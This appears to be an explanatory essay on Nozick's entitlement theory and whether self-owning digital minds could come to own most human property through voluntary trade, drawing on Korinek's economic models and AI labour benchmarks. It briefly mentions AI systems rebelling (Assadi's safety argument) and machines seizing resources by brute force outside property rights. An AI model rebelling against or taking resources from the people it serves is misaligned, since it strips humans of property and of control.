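# Could digital minds acquire most human property through voluntary trade? What entitlement theory permits and protects

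## What does entitlement theory protect, and what is the worry about digital minds?

Entitlement theory is an account of justice in property. The American philosopher Robert Nozick (1938–2002) set it out in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), a defence of a minimal state that protects life, liberty, property and contract and does little else. According to the theory, a person's holdings (the land, shares, money, goods and other things they own) are just if they came about in the right way, regardless of their size or the good that somebody else could do with them.

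Philosophers have mostly debated entitlement theory as a view of taxation and of inequality between humans. Digital minds, meaning minds that run on computer hardware, would raise a different problem. Suppose that these minds make their own choices and have moral status, so that their interests count in their own right. They might work for less than any human, save more of what they earn, and outbid humans for land and other assets. In time they could own most property without having stolen anything. Entitlement theory gives humans a strong defence against theft, but it is much less clear that it gives them any defence against being consistently outbid.

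### Rights as limits on action

Nozick begins with rights that he thinks individuals have before any state or contract exists. These rights are negative: they rule out certain kinds of treatment but do not by themselves oblige anyone to help. They are side constraints, limits on how anyone may treat a person that hold even when breaking them would do more good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* gives an example. W is about to kill X, Y and Z, and A can stop him only by killing B, who has done nothing. On Nozick's view, A may not kill B. Three deaths may well be worse than one, but A's duty is to refrain from killing, not to minimize killings. Likewise, nobody may rob one person to prevent three robberies, let alone to make a fourth person happier.

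The argument for side constraints rests on the separateness of persons. Someone who goes to the dentist accepts pain now to avoid worse pain later, which is sensible because the same person suffers the pain and gets the benefit. Utilitarians, who judge actions by the total well-being they produce, reason about a whole society in much the same way. Nozick objects that there are only individuals, with no social being to enjoy the overall gain, and that sacrificing one of them "uses him and benefits the others".

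This argument has a gap, because a utilitarian need not believe in a social being. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a utilitarian can hold that reducing net losses is rational whoever bears them, and that the dentist's patient is just the special case involving one person. And even if one person's losses cannot be set against another's gains, it follows only that nobody has to make the sacrifice. Nozick needs the further claim that imposing the sacrifice wrongs the victim, and he offers suggestive material for it but no compelling proof. He also declines to settle whether one may violate the constraints to avert "catastrophic moral horror", which matters more when one side's possible gains are enormous.

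Nozick's constraints protect property more firmly in some chapters than in others. Where he explains how a state could arise, he allows people to cross some of one another's boundaries without consent if they pay full compensation (a liability rule, in legal terms). In his chapter on distributive justice, he applies a stronger rule to holdings. Owning a thing means having the right to decide what happens to it, and compensation does not excuse taking it (a property rule). This rule would be much more favourable to humans with rich digital neighbours. A digital mind that wanted a human's farm would have to wait until the farmer agreed to sell, whereas under a liability rule it could take the farm and send the money.

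### How a holding becomes just

The theory has three principles. The principle of acquisition covers how someone comes to own a thing that nobody owned before. The principle of transfer covers how ownership passes from one owner to another, such as by gift or sale. The principle of rectification covers what should happen when someone has broken either of these rules, as when a thief must return a stolen goat. A holding is just if the thing was first acquired justly and every later transfer was just, or if the holding repairs an earlier injustice. A distribution is just when every holding in it is just. Nozick adds a limit, the Lockean proviso, under which taking ownership of an unowned thing must not leave others worse off by ending their freedom to use it.

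Nozick never wrote out the three principles. He called each a "complicated truth" and left readers to fill in the content from their own sense of what entitles someone to property. Working on unowned material seems to be the right sort of basis for owning it, unlike merely wanting it. The philosopher G. A. Cohen challenged this vagueness with a story about a rolling pin that rolls downhill from one kitchen into another, where the neighbour mistakes it for the one he had lost. Nobody has acted unjustly, so Cohen concluded that Nozick must award the neighbour the pin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects that reading, because a just transfer requires more than the absence of wrongdoing. Presumably, the dealings must also be informed and voluntary on both sides. Still, Cohen's example shows how little Nozick specified, and any verdict on trade with digital minds has to rely on principles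 that he only sketched.

All three are historical principles, which means that whether a distribution is just depends on how it came about. A patterned principle, in the broad sense, requires holdings to match some pattern or outcome, such as equality, need, a guaranteed minimum or a fixed share for each group. (Nozick sometimes separates principles that depend only on the figures from those that depend on a feature such as desert, but he uses "patterned" for both when he argues against them.) The contrast between historical and patterned principles shows in a case where three people have incomes of 4, 22 and 13 under one arrangement, and 20, 8 and 8 under another. The first has the larger total, 39 against 36, so someone who cares only about totals will choose it. But under the first, the person with 4 is the slave of the person with 22, and the third is the overseer. Under the second, the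 slave is free. The incomes don't show this, and almost everyone would want to know it before calling either arrangement just.

Voluntary transfers also upset patterns of distribution. Nozick asks readers to imagine a society that has achieved whatever pattern they favor. A million fans then each pay 25 cents to watch the basketball star Wilt Chamberlain play. Chamberlain is now $250,000 richer and holdings no longer fit the pattern, though every fan paid willingly from the share the pattern had assigned them. Maintaining the pattern would require continually forbidding such payments or repeatedly taking back the proceeds.

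### Beings that gain more from the same resources

Nozick also argued against utilitarianism by imagining "utility monsters", beings that gain far more from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue that computer technology could make such beings real. They prefer the less insulting term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being, and they describe nine ways a digital mind might become one.

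The first is copying. Anyone with spare hardware can duplicate a mind that is software, and the copy is an adult from the start. A population of digital minds could therefore grow exponentially until it ran short of hardware or something else, and each new mind would have its own interests. Millions of good lives are easy enough to imagine, whereas the philosopher Derek Parfit doubted that anyone can imagine a single life millions of times more worth living than the best human life.

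Digital minds could also have a lower cost of living. A digital mind needs electricity and a share of a computer, while a human needs food, housing, transport and medicine. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, a total of 120 months of life. The figures are illustrative.

Shulman and Bostrom expect that, with enough hardware, digital minds of roughly human ability could also think thousands of times faster than people, and perhaps millions. At first the cost would rise roughly in proportion to the speed, so running faster would not make a mind's experience any cheaper. But a digital mind with ten times the income could buy almost ten times as much subjective time, meaning time as the mind experiences it, while a person cannot buy a lifespan ten times as long.

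The fourth way concerns pleasure. Hunger regulates how much people enjoy food, and boredom and tolerance weaken most other pleasures, because evolution shaped enjoyment to serve reproduction. A designer could leave out these limits. Shulman and Bostrom add, more speculatively, that evolution may have made the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can end all of an animal's chances of offspring, while no single meal improves those chances by a comparable amount. Designed minds might have pleasures as strong as those pains. This argument matters little to anyone who doubts that pleasure is what makes a life go well, whereas the cost of living matters on almost any view that gives digital minds moral status and addresses how to divide scarce resources.

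A simple utilitarian would favor moving energy from humans to digital minds, because the energy that gives a human one month of life would give digital minds 120. Among humans, such transfers normally reach a stopping point, because an extra dollar does less for someone who already has plenty. But digital minds can be copied, so once the existing ones have enough, the next unit of energy can support a new one, with the same gain as before. Shulman and Bostrom write that, if everyone complied with the simple view, humans ought to hand over everything and "let humanity perish if we are no longer instrumentally useful". They do not recommend this, and look for arrangements under which both populations would flourish.

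Not everyone agrees that such cases discredit utilitarianism. Chappell's *Negative Utility Monsters* changes the example so that the monster starts out suffering massively, and suggests that intuitions about who should come first may then reverse. That may weaken Nozick's objection as an argument in moral theory, but it is less reassuring for a human owner whose land would help an already flourishing digital mind flourish more.

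Entitlement theory forbids seizing a farmer's energy supply on the grounds that 120 months of digital life outweigh one month of hers. Seizing it would use her for the benefit of others, which is wrong however large the benefit. Shulman and Bostrom similarly say that deontological theories, which hold that some acts are wrong whatever good they do, often treat giving away one's own possessions as generous beyond duty but redistributing other people's as impermissible. The farmer may leave her whole estate to digital minds, but nobody may give it to them without her consent.

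The firm prohibition on taking human property assumes that digital minds have the same moral status as humans and no more. Besides super-beneficiaries, Shulman and Bostrom discuss super-patients, beings whose interests would count for more because their moral status is higher than a human's. Nozick had asked whether creatures from another galaxy might stand to humans as humans stand to animals, and whether they could then justifiably sacrifice humans for their own ends. He found the idea hard to exclude. If it were true, the prohibition would not fully protect humans from such beings.

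### The rule that protects the buyer

Suppose a digital mind never takes anything without consent. It keeps accounts for a fee too low for a human accountant to live on, saves most of the money, and offers a farmer a good price for her land. She thinks it over and accepts. The digital mind has title to its fees because its clients agreed to pay them, and to the land because the farmer agreed to sell. If her title was sound and nobody lied or made threats, both holdings are just under the principles of acquisition and transfer. The neighbouring farmer then sells too, and so do most of the others over the following decades.

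Under a historical principle, each of these sales can be assessed separately. If they all pass, the only remaining test of the result is the proviso. Humans now own hardly any farmland, but that is a fact about the pattern of ownership, and patterns carry no weight in the theory. A government that taxed the digital landowners to return half the fields to humans would be taking from some to benefit others, which the theory also ruled out when humans were the owners. The government could not justify the tax by arguing that humans need the land more, because the theory rejected the same argument from need when it was made for the super-beneficiaries.

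Nothing in Nozick's account of the basis for side constraints justifies excluding digital minds. He considers rationality, free will, moral agency and the ability to guide one's life by an overall conception of it. A digital mind that makes its own choices could have all of these traits, so anyone who wants to limit the protection to humans needs a different justification.

Shulman and Bostrom write that respecting rights might not be enough to protect human interests, which could suffer "even if we postulate that no deontological violations would occur". They reason that super-beneficiaries could have stronger moral claims to state aid, natural resources and other scarce goods, which would reduce what humans could defensibly claim. A follower of Nozick can dismiss part of this, because nobody in a minimal state has a claim to general welfare payments that they could lose to a needier rival.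 But displaced human workers would then have no such payments to fall back on. Digital minds could also buy land without any moral claim to it, as long as the owner accepted their offer. Human interests could therefore suffer under entitlement theory too, though more because of the market than because of competing claims to aid.

### Owned machines and self-owning minds

People who predict that AI will end up with all the wealth often conflate two scenarios. In one, humans own the AI systems and receive the revenue from their work. A small number of people may become immensely rich while nobody will pay for the labour of others. That would be a serious problem of distribution among humans, but humans would still own all the land and factories. This scenario is close to present arrangements, in which AIs exist entirely under the ownership and control of others, according to the essay *AI welfare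 vs. AI rights*.

In the other scenario, digital minds own themselves and what they earn. The writer Guive Assadi has proposed something similar. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), he says AIs should have the right to earn wages and not be forced to do tasks, to make contracts, and to hold any property that a human may hold, such as stocks, land or bonds. He argues for this on grounds of safety rather than justice, because he thinks AIs with something to lose would be less likely to rebel. In *The case for AI property rights*, he also describes a future in which human labour is obsolete and humans are "pure rentiers", living on the income from what they own. He expects companies to have to persuade their AIs to pay back the costs of training and running them. Some of the digital minds' earnings would then go to humans, but as payments from one owner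 to another.

Suppose an AI system earns a million dollars and buys an apartment block. If humans own the system, its shareholders own the block, which later passes to their heirs or to whoever buys them out. If the system owns itself, the block belongs to the system, and no human has title to any part of it. The number of such owners would probably also grow over time. The essay *personhood for digital minds is good* predicts that digital minds will become more numerous if they can exist on their own and not as human property.

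Keeping the machines as property would avoid the second scenario, but entitlement theory is an awkward basis for owning minds with moral status. Nozick wrote little about self-ownership. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he came closest when he remarked that earlier theorists who spoke of people as having property in themselves and their labour viewed each person as having a right to decide what would become of himself. He also held that creating a person does not entitle the creator to do whatever they like with that person. Both ideas seem to apply to digital minds with little change, though a defender of human ownership could dispute them. The problem of accumulation through trade assumes, for the sake of argument, that nobody owns the digital mind, that it may turn down work, and that its wages are its own to save or spend.

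## How could digital minds come to hold most resources by trade alone?

If farmers keep selling land to digital minds, the digital minds must be getting money from somewhere, and there must be a reason they rarely sell land back. Economists who have studied the problem reason that once software can do a worker's job, anyone with hardware can produce more workers, but nobody can produce more land. Labour should then become cheap and land expensive.

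Firms and digital minds make copies until one more copy would earn only its subsistence cost, the resources that keep it in existence for a period. Humans who do the same work have to accept the same pay. All these workers need land and energy, so rents rise. (Rent here means income from owning a fixed factor, a productive resource whose supply nobody can increase.) Digital minds with savings then buy the land and energy sources and collect the rent.

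### Korinek's model

The economist Anton Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, set out a model of this process that treats humans and machines alike. In textbook economics, humans consume and machines absorb investment. Korinek treats both as entities that use resources to maintain themselves and multiply, and that supply labour in return. Nothing in the model requires the machines to be conscious, so it covers digital minds along with simpler software. Its simplest version has one production formula:

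Y = T^α (A_h L_h + A_m L_m)^(1−α)

Y is the economy's output in one period, a single good that feeds humans and powers digital minds. T is the quantity of the fixed factor, such as land or energy. L_h and L_m are the quantities of human and digital labour. A_h and A_m are their productivities, so a unit of digital labour with A_m = 10 does ten times the work of a unit of human labour with A_h = 1. The sum in brackets is effective labour, the total amount of work done. The exponent α, which lies between 0 and 1, is the share of output that goes to the owners of the fixed factor. Workers get the rest, 1 − α.

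The result depends mainly on two assumptions in the formula. First, the formula adds human and digital labour together, which makes them perfect substitutes: an employer cares only about how much work gets done, not who does it. Second, the exponent on labour is below 1, so returns diminish, meaning that twice as many workers on the same land produce less than twice as much. In a competitive market, a worker's wage equals the extra output from employing that worker, so wages fall as effective labour grows, while rent, which is α times Y, rises.

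One unit of humans costs s_h to sustain, and one unit of digital minds costs s_m. Korinek starts from an economy of humans alone, whose population has grown until output just covers subsistence. Digital minds stay out of this economy if (1 − α)A_m/s_m is less than A_h/s_h, because a copy would then earn less than it costs to run. Copying becomes profitable above that threshold.

### A worked example

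Let α = 0.5 and T = 1, with one unit of humans, A_h = 1, and both subsistence costs equal to 1. Without digital minds, effective labour and output are both 1, and wages and rent are 0.5 each. If the humans own the land, their total income of 1 exactly covers their subsistence. Digital minds can enter this economy once A_m exceeds 2.

If A_m = 10, the first digital minds earn 5 per unit, which is ten times the human wage and five times what they need, so there is a strong incentive to make more of them. Each new copy lowers everyone's wage a little. Copying stops when a unit of digital minds earns only the 1 it needs, which happens when effective labour reaches 25.

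| Effective labour | Wage of one unit of digital minds | Wage of one unit of humans | Total rent | Human income if humans own all the land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the first digital minds arrive) | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 25 (copying stops) | 1 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 2.6 |

At the end there are 2.4 units of digital minds and output is 5. Digital minds earn 2.4 in wages, humans earn 0.1, and landowners receive 2.5. If humans own all the land, they have 2.6 altogether, far more than before. If they own none, they have only their wages of 0.1, a tenth of what they need to stay alive.

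As long as copying continues until digital minds earn only their subsistence cost, a unit of human labour earns A_h × s_m/A_m, the cost of having digital minds do the same work. This gives the human wage of 0.1, which doesn't depend on a human's own needs. If A_m rises to 100, the human wage falls to 0.01 and rent rises to 25.

In practice, a worker whose market wage is 0.1 would often have no job. Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, point out that if a worker's output falls below the worker's cost of living, employers may not hire at the market wage, because nobody could live on it and stay productive. Without government support, these workers end up unemployed.

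### "Emancipated but broke"

When humans own all the land in the example, digital minds get their subsistence cost and humans get everything else. Korinek offers two readings of this outcome. Humans may own everything, including the machines, or the machines may own themselves but hold no land, in which case they are "emancipated but broke". Humans receive the same income under both readings. In this model, then, letting digital minds own themselves and their wages doesn't reduce human income, as long as copying keeps those wages at subsistence and humans keep the land.

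Who owns the land matters far more. If digital minds own all of it and spend the rent on running more copies, there can be 10 units of them, producing 10 units of output. Each unit earns a wage of 0.5 and receives another 0.5 in rent. A remaining human worker would earn 0.05, half the already inadequate wage in the earlier case. Digital minds without land could not support themselves either, because their wage would be below their subsistence cost.

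Between these extremes, humans and digital minds each own some of the land. At the prices in the last row of the table, one unit of humans earns 0.1 from work and needs another 0.9 from rent, so humans could support themselves by owning 36 percent of the land.

Korinek also considers a more general economy with many goods. He finds that as machine productivity keeps growing, human wages and population both tend to zero, with three exceptions.

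Humans survive if their population stays at what Korinek calls the human maximum, the largest human population the economy can sustain. This requires that humans receive all the rent, which Korinek describes in shorthand as machines having no "property rights". Banning machines from owning land and other fixed factors would be enough, since machines that own only their wages are compatible with the human maximum. But either ban, on all machine property or only on fixed factors, would prevent purchases from willing sellers, which entitlement theory does not allow without special justification.

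Humans also survive if digital minds have no use for any of the fixed factors that go into human consumption goods. If people needed only farmland and digital minds needed only desert, growth in the digital population would not push up the price of food. Both populations need energy, which makes this condition hard to meet, though not impossible. Korinek and Stiglitz note that humans consume only about 0.1 percent of the energy the earth receives from the sun, and that AI might overcome one resource limit after another, for instance by collecting energy beyond the earth.

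The remaining exception is a case where at least one good essential to digital minds requires human labour. Humans' preference for human priests or waiters doesn't qualify, because the demand has to come from the digital minds. It is difficult to name a good that would meet this condition for long.

Korinek's general result is harsher than the worked example, in which humans could live on 36 percent of the land. Nothing in the example would make them die out as long as they held that share. The general result presumably depends on humans losing their land over time, or on the goods they need rising in price faster than their rents.

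### How broke workers become landowners

Digital minds can acquire most resources through trade only if some of them earn more than they need to subsist. A digital mind that earns only enough to subsist has nothing left over to buy land with. If copying is fast and competition is fierce, wages could fall to that level, leaving humans owning everything.

The table shows one way this could happen. The first arrivals earn 5 and need 1, so they can save 4 per unit in every period until copying catches up. They can also buy land while total rent is still 0.5, before it rises to 2.5. Later on, a digital mind that is more productive than the typical copy would keep earning a surplus, much as a star surgeon earns more than other surgeons. Korinek mentions "machine agency rents" for sufficiently intelligent machines, which presumably means income that they can hold on to because nobody fully controls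 them. In a later presentation, Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, lists an initial endowment, superior productivity and greater patience as ways in which machines could gain resources within a system of property rights. (He lists rent extraction through superior intelligence and brute force as routes outside it.)

However rich a digital mind is, it can buy land only if the owner will sell, and an owner who foresees rising rents will ask for a price that reflects them. Korinek and Stiglitz give two reasons why such an owner might still sell. Humans may be less patient than digital minds, and digital minds may earn higher returns from the same land, so they can offer more than any human buyer. Patience alone can make a large difference. Land that yields 2.5 a year forever is worth 50 to an owner who discounts at 5 percent a year and 125 to a buyer who discounts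 at 2 percent. At any price in between, both would think they had made a good deal. Korinek and Stiglitz think the temptation to sell is serious enough that they consider forbidding such sales.

Their account draws on Korinek's model and describes the process in several phases. It assumes that humans don't or can't own the AIs, and that the AIs respect human property.

At first, people without the skills that suit an AI-dominated economy see their incomes fall. Humanity as a whole gains, because trade with AI entities is profitable and goods become cheaper to produce. These entities compete mainly for things that matter little to most people, such as silicon. They bid up the price of whatever they need in order to multiply or improve, including intellectual property and the labour of skilled programmers, so some humans do very well.

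As the AI entities become more numerous and more efficient, they start to compete for land and energy. Computing power per dollar had doubled roughly every two years, while humans turn food into offspring about as slowly as they always have. Prices of land and energy rise beyond what ordinary people can afford. In the last phase, humans consume less and their numbers decline. Korinek and Stiglitz do not think this requires starvation, because enough people might decide that, at those prices, they cannot give children the space, education and prospects they would want for them.

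Digital minds that need energy, chips and repairs are customers too, so Korinek considers it a fallacy to object that such an economy would collapse for lack of customers. In his model, an economy in which machines produce only for other machines works.

### What comparative advantage guarantees

A more serious objection appeals to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose a digital mind can write 100 reports or tend 10 gardens in a day, and a human can write one report or tend one garden. The digital mind gives up 10 reports for each garden it tends, while the human gives up only one. If the human tends a garden in return for five reports, both gain. Benzell and Fradkin discuss this argument in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, using a common comparison of humans with ants.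 Ants are small and weak, but a superior intelligence might still trade with them because its time has other uses.

The argument is correct but incomplete, because the human's pay depends on how scarce digital minds are. Suppose a digital mind costs $10 a day to run and anyone can start another. A client can then have a garden tended for $1, and nobody has a financial reason to pay a human more. The human still gains by taking the dollar, but if food and housing cost $20 a day, someone with no other income cannot live on it.

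Comparative advantage describes gains relative to not trading, not relative to life before digital minds arrived. A farmer who could feed herself from her own fields can only gain from trade as long as she keeps them, but a worker without land has no such alternative. In the worked example, a landless human's wage falls from 0.5 to 0.1 when digital minds arrive, yet refusing to trade would leave that person with nothing.

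### Do human wages have to fall?

The collapse in wages depends heavily on perfect substitution. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily employers can replace one input with another, and it is infinite in Korinek's formula. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) models lower values. In that model, an expansion of AI reduces labour's share of total income whenever the elasticity is above 1, but reduces wages only when it is above roughly 3. Between those values, wages rise while labour's share falls.

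In that middle range, digital minds could buy up land even while human wages rise. If they own what they earn, their growing share of income gives them growing purchasing power. Humans would be more comfortable during this accumulation than if their wages were falling, and perhaps less likely to notice it.

Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, give empirical support for optimism about near-term wages. They estimate that labour's share of income in the United States and eleven other industrialized countries is above the level that would maximize wages, so further automation should raise wages. They calculate that the falling labour share accounted for 16 percent of the growth in US real wages between 1954 and 2019. But during those decades machines replaced people in some tasks and left them many others, so the estimates are weak evidence about an economy in which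 digital minds can do every task.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model the move from one situation to the other. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can perform all the tasks humans can.) They divide work into very small tasks, rank them by how much computation a machine needs to perform them, and suppose that automation moves steadily up the ranking. The tasks complement one another, so human work on the remaining tasks becomes more valuable as machines take over the others. For a given stock of capital, automation therefore raises wages at first and lowers them later.

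Wages after that depend on how complex human tasks can get. If there is no upper limit, and enough very complex tasks remain, wages can rise forever. If there is a limit, which seems plausible because the human brain has finite computing power, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse no matter how much people save. Wages can also collapse earlier if automation outpaces capital accumulation. In one of the simulations, they fall after a burst of automation and then recover, because many hard tasks remain and capital catches up. Fixed factors such as minerals worsen the outlook for wages, as in Korinek's earlier model.

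Korinek and Suh also consider jobs that society reserves for humans, such as those of priests and judges. Enough of these "nostalgic jobs" could keep wages growing even when machines could do everything. But in their model, a single representative household owns all the capital and supplies all the labour, so it can afford human judges whatever happens to wages. If digital minds held most of the wealth, demand for human judges would depend on what the remaining human owners could pay for and on whether digital minds also wanted human judges.

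Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a more mixed conclusion about a world in which computers can do all economically valuable work. He distinguishes bottleneck work from supplementary work. Growth would stall without the first but can continue without the second. As computing resources expand, the economy automates all bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people. Fortune (2026) reported his suggestion that much of today's work may never be automated because it isn't important enough to justify the computing power.

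Keeping a job under these conditions does not guarantee good pay. Restrepo finds that wages converge to the opportunity cost of the computing resources that could replace the worker, meaning the value of those resources in their best other use. The wage could be high if those other uses are very valuable, but it will be low if the resources are abundant. In either case, labour's share of national income goes to zero, because output grows with computing power and the number of human workers does not keep up. A person could earn a decent wage and still be unable to compete for land with owners whose income was thousands of times larger.

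*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) separates workers whom AI can replace from workers whose labour complements it. During the transition to AI, Korinek's wage rule applies only to the replaceable workers, whose wage equals the price of AI. Workers who complement AI may gain as long as it cannot replace them too.

The argument also assumes that digital minds compete with one another. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, review experiments and market studies in which independent pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level. Digital minds might keep their wages high in a similar way, or agree to limit copying. Human pay would then fall less, since humans could charge nearly as much as their digital rivals, but digital minds would also save more and so buy land faster. Hadfield and Koh add that nobody yet knows how well textbook models describe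 AI agents. Some researchers have found that language models choose as if they were maximizing expected utility, weighing outcomes by value and probability, while others dispute that the models have stable preferences at all.

### What AI labour can do, and what it costs

The best direct evidence on substitution comes from the Remote Labor Index, which tests whether AI agents can complete freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges compare each result with a paid professional's work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5 percent of projects when the index first appeared. By July 2026 the best score was 15.8 percent, from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In November, Anthropic reported in *Claude Fable 5.2* that the new model scored 41.3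 percent, about twice the scores of Claude Opus 5.5 (21.3 percent) and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (20.8 percent).

The failures are hard to predict. The Center for AI Safety found that success did not become less likely as projects took humans longer. Current models finish in minutes some coding and digital art projects that would take a person hours, but they could not reliably transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly. Digital labour is therefore a very good substitute for human labour in some work and a poor one in other work, whereas labour in Korinek's formula is uniform.

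The cost of AI work is closer to the human price once failed attempts are counted. The Decoder reports that the index contains 240 projects worth $144,000 in all, an average of $600 each. In the July tests, Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on a project, but most of its attempts failed. If it had used the full budget every time, each acceptable result would have cost about $950, more than the human price. With the same budget and a success rate of 41.3 percent, each would cost about $360.

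Somebody also has to check which results are acceptable. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and found that it overestimated the success rates of two newer models by a factor of two to three, so for now people have to do the checking. Jobs with more context may be harder still. In a November 2026 trial described in *Our latest work*, Epoch AI gave six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee.

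But AI prices are falling quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given score on a test has dropped about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75 percent on a set of PhD-level science questions cost 30 cents per question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. If whole freelance projects followed the same trend, a $600 job would cost $46 after one year and less than $4 after two. Under Korinek's wage rule, the pay of a human doing identical work would fall with it.

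AI prices may fall more slowly than that. Roodman and Bye call tests an imperfect proxy for market costs and find that the price of any given level of performance drops about 75-fold a year at first but only about fivefold a year after two years. Estimates also vary widely with the method. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier figures ranging from about threefold a year on one mathematics test to a thousandfold for some token prices (companies sell AI output by the token, a short piece of text). The most capable models can also cost more than their predecessors. The Center for AI Safety gave Fable 5 three times the usual budget because its tokens were more expensive.

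Hardware also limits copying. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, calculate that the computing hardware produced over two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on the most capable models of October 2026, or billions on cheaper ones. They base this on shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits the production of AI chips, and warn that slow construction of data centres could delay the hardware's use. A shortage of chips would keep digital minds expensive to run, which would keep up the wages of the humans who compete with them. Meanwhile, the owners of the chips would collect much of the gain. Korinek and Suh expect such returns to be temporary because people can manufacture more chips until they earn no more than other capital, though this may take a long time. People cannot make more land in the same way, so landowners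 can go on collecting rent for as long as they decline to sell.

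## Would humans become poorer, or only own a smaller share?

A farmer who sells a field worth $100,000 for $100,000 is as rich after the sale as before. If every human landowner did this and put the money into shares or bonds, digital minds could own all the farmland while humans held as much wealth as ever. Humans become poorer only if something else also happens, for example if their wages fall, they spend the proceeds, or the land and energy they need become more expensive once they no longer own any.

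Humans can own a smaller share of total wealth without becoming poorer. Someone with $1 million in a world with $1 billion owns 0.1 percent of it. If that person's wealth doubles to $2 million while the world's grows to $20 billion, their share falls to 0.01 percent.

### What the seller does with the money

The land in the earlier example, which yields 2.5 a year, is worth 50 to a human owner who discounts at 5 percent and 125 to a digital buyer that discounts at 2 percent. If she sells it for 80, she gets 30 more than it was worth to her, and the digital mind pays 45 less than it was worth to the digital mind.

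If she puts the whole 80 into other assets with the same yield as the land, which is just over 3 percent at that price, her income is still 2.5. The digital mind now has land in place of savings, and neither side's share of total wealth has changed.

She might instead spend the money evenly over twenty years, earning the same yield on whatever remains. That would give her about 5.4 a year, more than twice her old rent, until the money runs out. This is a sensible choice given her impatience, because at a 5 percent discount rate the twenty years of spending are worth about 68 to her, while the land was worth only 50. But her children will inherit nothing, when they would have inherited 2.5 a year forever. Under entitlement theory, they have no complaint, since the land was hers to sell.

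Milder impatience has the same effect more slowly. Economists often assume that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction. Under that assumption, people who live off their investments spend a fraction of their wealth each year equal to their discount rate. The farmer would spend 4 of her 80 in the first year but earn only 2.5, so she would have to sell some assets. A digital mind with the same 80 would spend 1.6 and reinvest the remaining 0.9 of its income.

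When a seller reinvests also matters. If patient digital minds become the main buyers of every kind of asset, they will bid prices up until yields approach 2 percent. A seller who bought other assets immediately gains from that rise, while one who kept 80 in cash until then can buy an income of only 1.6. *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero 2026) describes a similar feedback without digital owners, in which AI shifts income toward capital owners who save a lot, and their saving lowers interest rates.

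Finally, unlike most other assets, land protects its owner against rising rents. A fair price reflects the rents that buyers and sellers expect, but rents may rise further. If the farmer's old field then costs 5 a year to rent, she would need two years of income from her reinvested proceeds to rent it for one year.

### The same share at very different levels of wealth

Now suppose that digital minds start with 0.1 percent of all wealth and that their wealth grows faster than human wealth by a constant gap g. The ratio of their wealth to human wealth after t years is

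(0.001 / 0.999) × e^(g × t)

Digital minds own half of everything when this ratio reaches 1, which takes ln(999)/g years, or about 6.9 divided by the gap. That is about 230 years if the gap is 3 percentage points a year, and about 69 years, less than a human lifetime, if it is 10 points. The human share then keeps falling, and before long it halves every 23 years in the slower case and every seven years in the faster one.

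A gap of 3 points equals the difference between the two discount rates in the land example, so under the same assumption about satisfaction, patience alone would produce it. A gap of 10 points would probably also require digital minds to earn higher returns or save a great deal from their wages.

The gap determines what share of wealth humans own, but not how much wealth they have. In every row of this table, the gap is 3 points and digital minds own half of all wealth after 230 years.

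| Yearly growth of human wealth | Yearly growth of digital minds' wealth | Human wealth after 230 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 5 percent | 100 times the starting level |
| 0 percent | 3 percent | unchanged |
| −1 percent | 2 percent | a tenth of the starting level |

Population growth would lower the figures per person. If the human population grew by 1 percent a year, it would rise tenfold over the 230 years, and the average person in the first row would be ten times richer rather than a hundred times.

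The distinction between share and level also applies to wages. *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) argues that labour's share of income reveals little about who gains from AI unless we also know how fast the economy is growing. If labour's share fell from 60 to 30 percent, total pay would return to its old level once the economy had doubled, which takes about seven years at 10 percent annual growth and 35 years at 2 percent. Some workers could still lose badly even if total pay held steady. And if digital minds own themselves, their wages also count as labour income, so labour's share could remain high in the national accounts while humans earned almost none of it.

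### Why fortunes might stop shrinking

Rich people already save more than others, yet their descendants do not own everything. In their essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel explain this by comparing extra capital to a third hammer, which is of little use to someone with two hands. When the rich accumulate more capital, each unit of it earns less, while wages rise because workers have more equipment to use. Inequality from saving alone therefore tends to correct itself.

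Robots that can use the hammers would end this correction, because capital could keep accumulating without running short of workers. Its owners would then receive a growing share of all income. Trammell and Patel expect almost everything to end up with the people who start out richest, save the most, take the right amount of risk and can commit themselves and their heirs to continue doing so. Rich investors may also earn higher returns, partly because the fastest-growing firms are often closed to public investors. Private firms held 8 percent of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 percent today.

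Families have often squandered their fortunes, but until now their children could still work. Trammell and Patel think that under full automation it would be practically impossible for the spender or the heirs to recover from a splurge. The farmer who spends her 80 over twenty years would be in that position.

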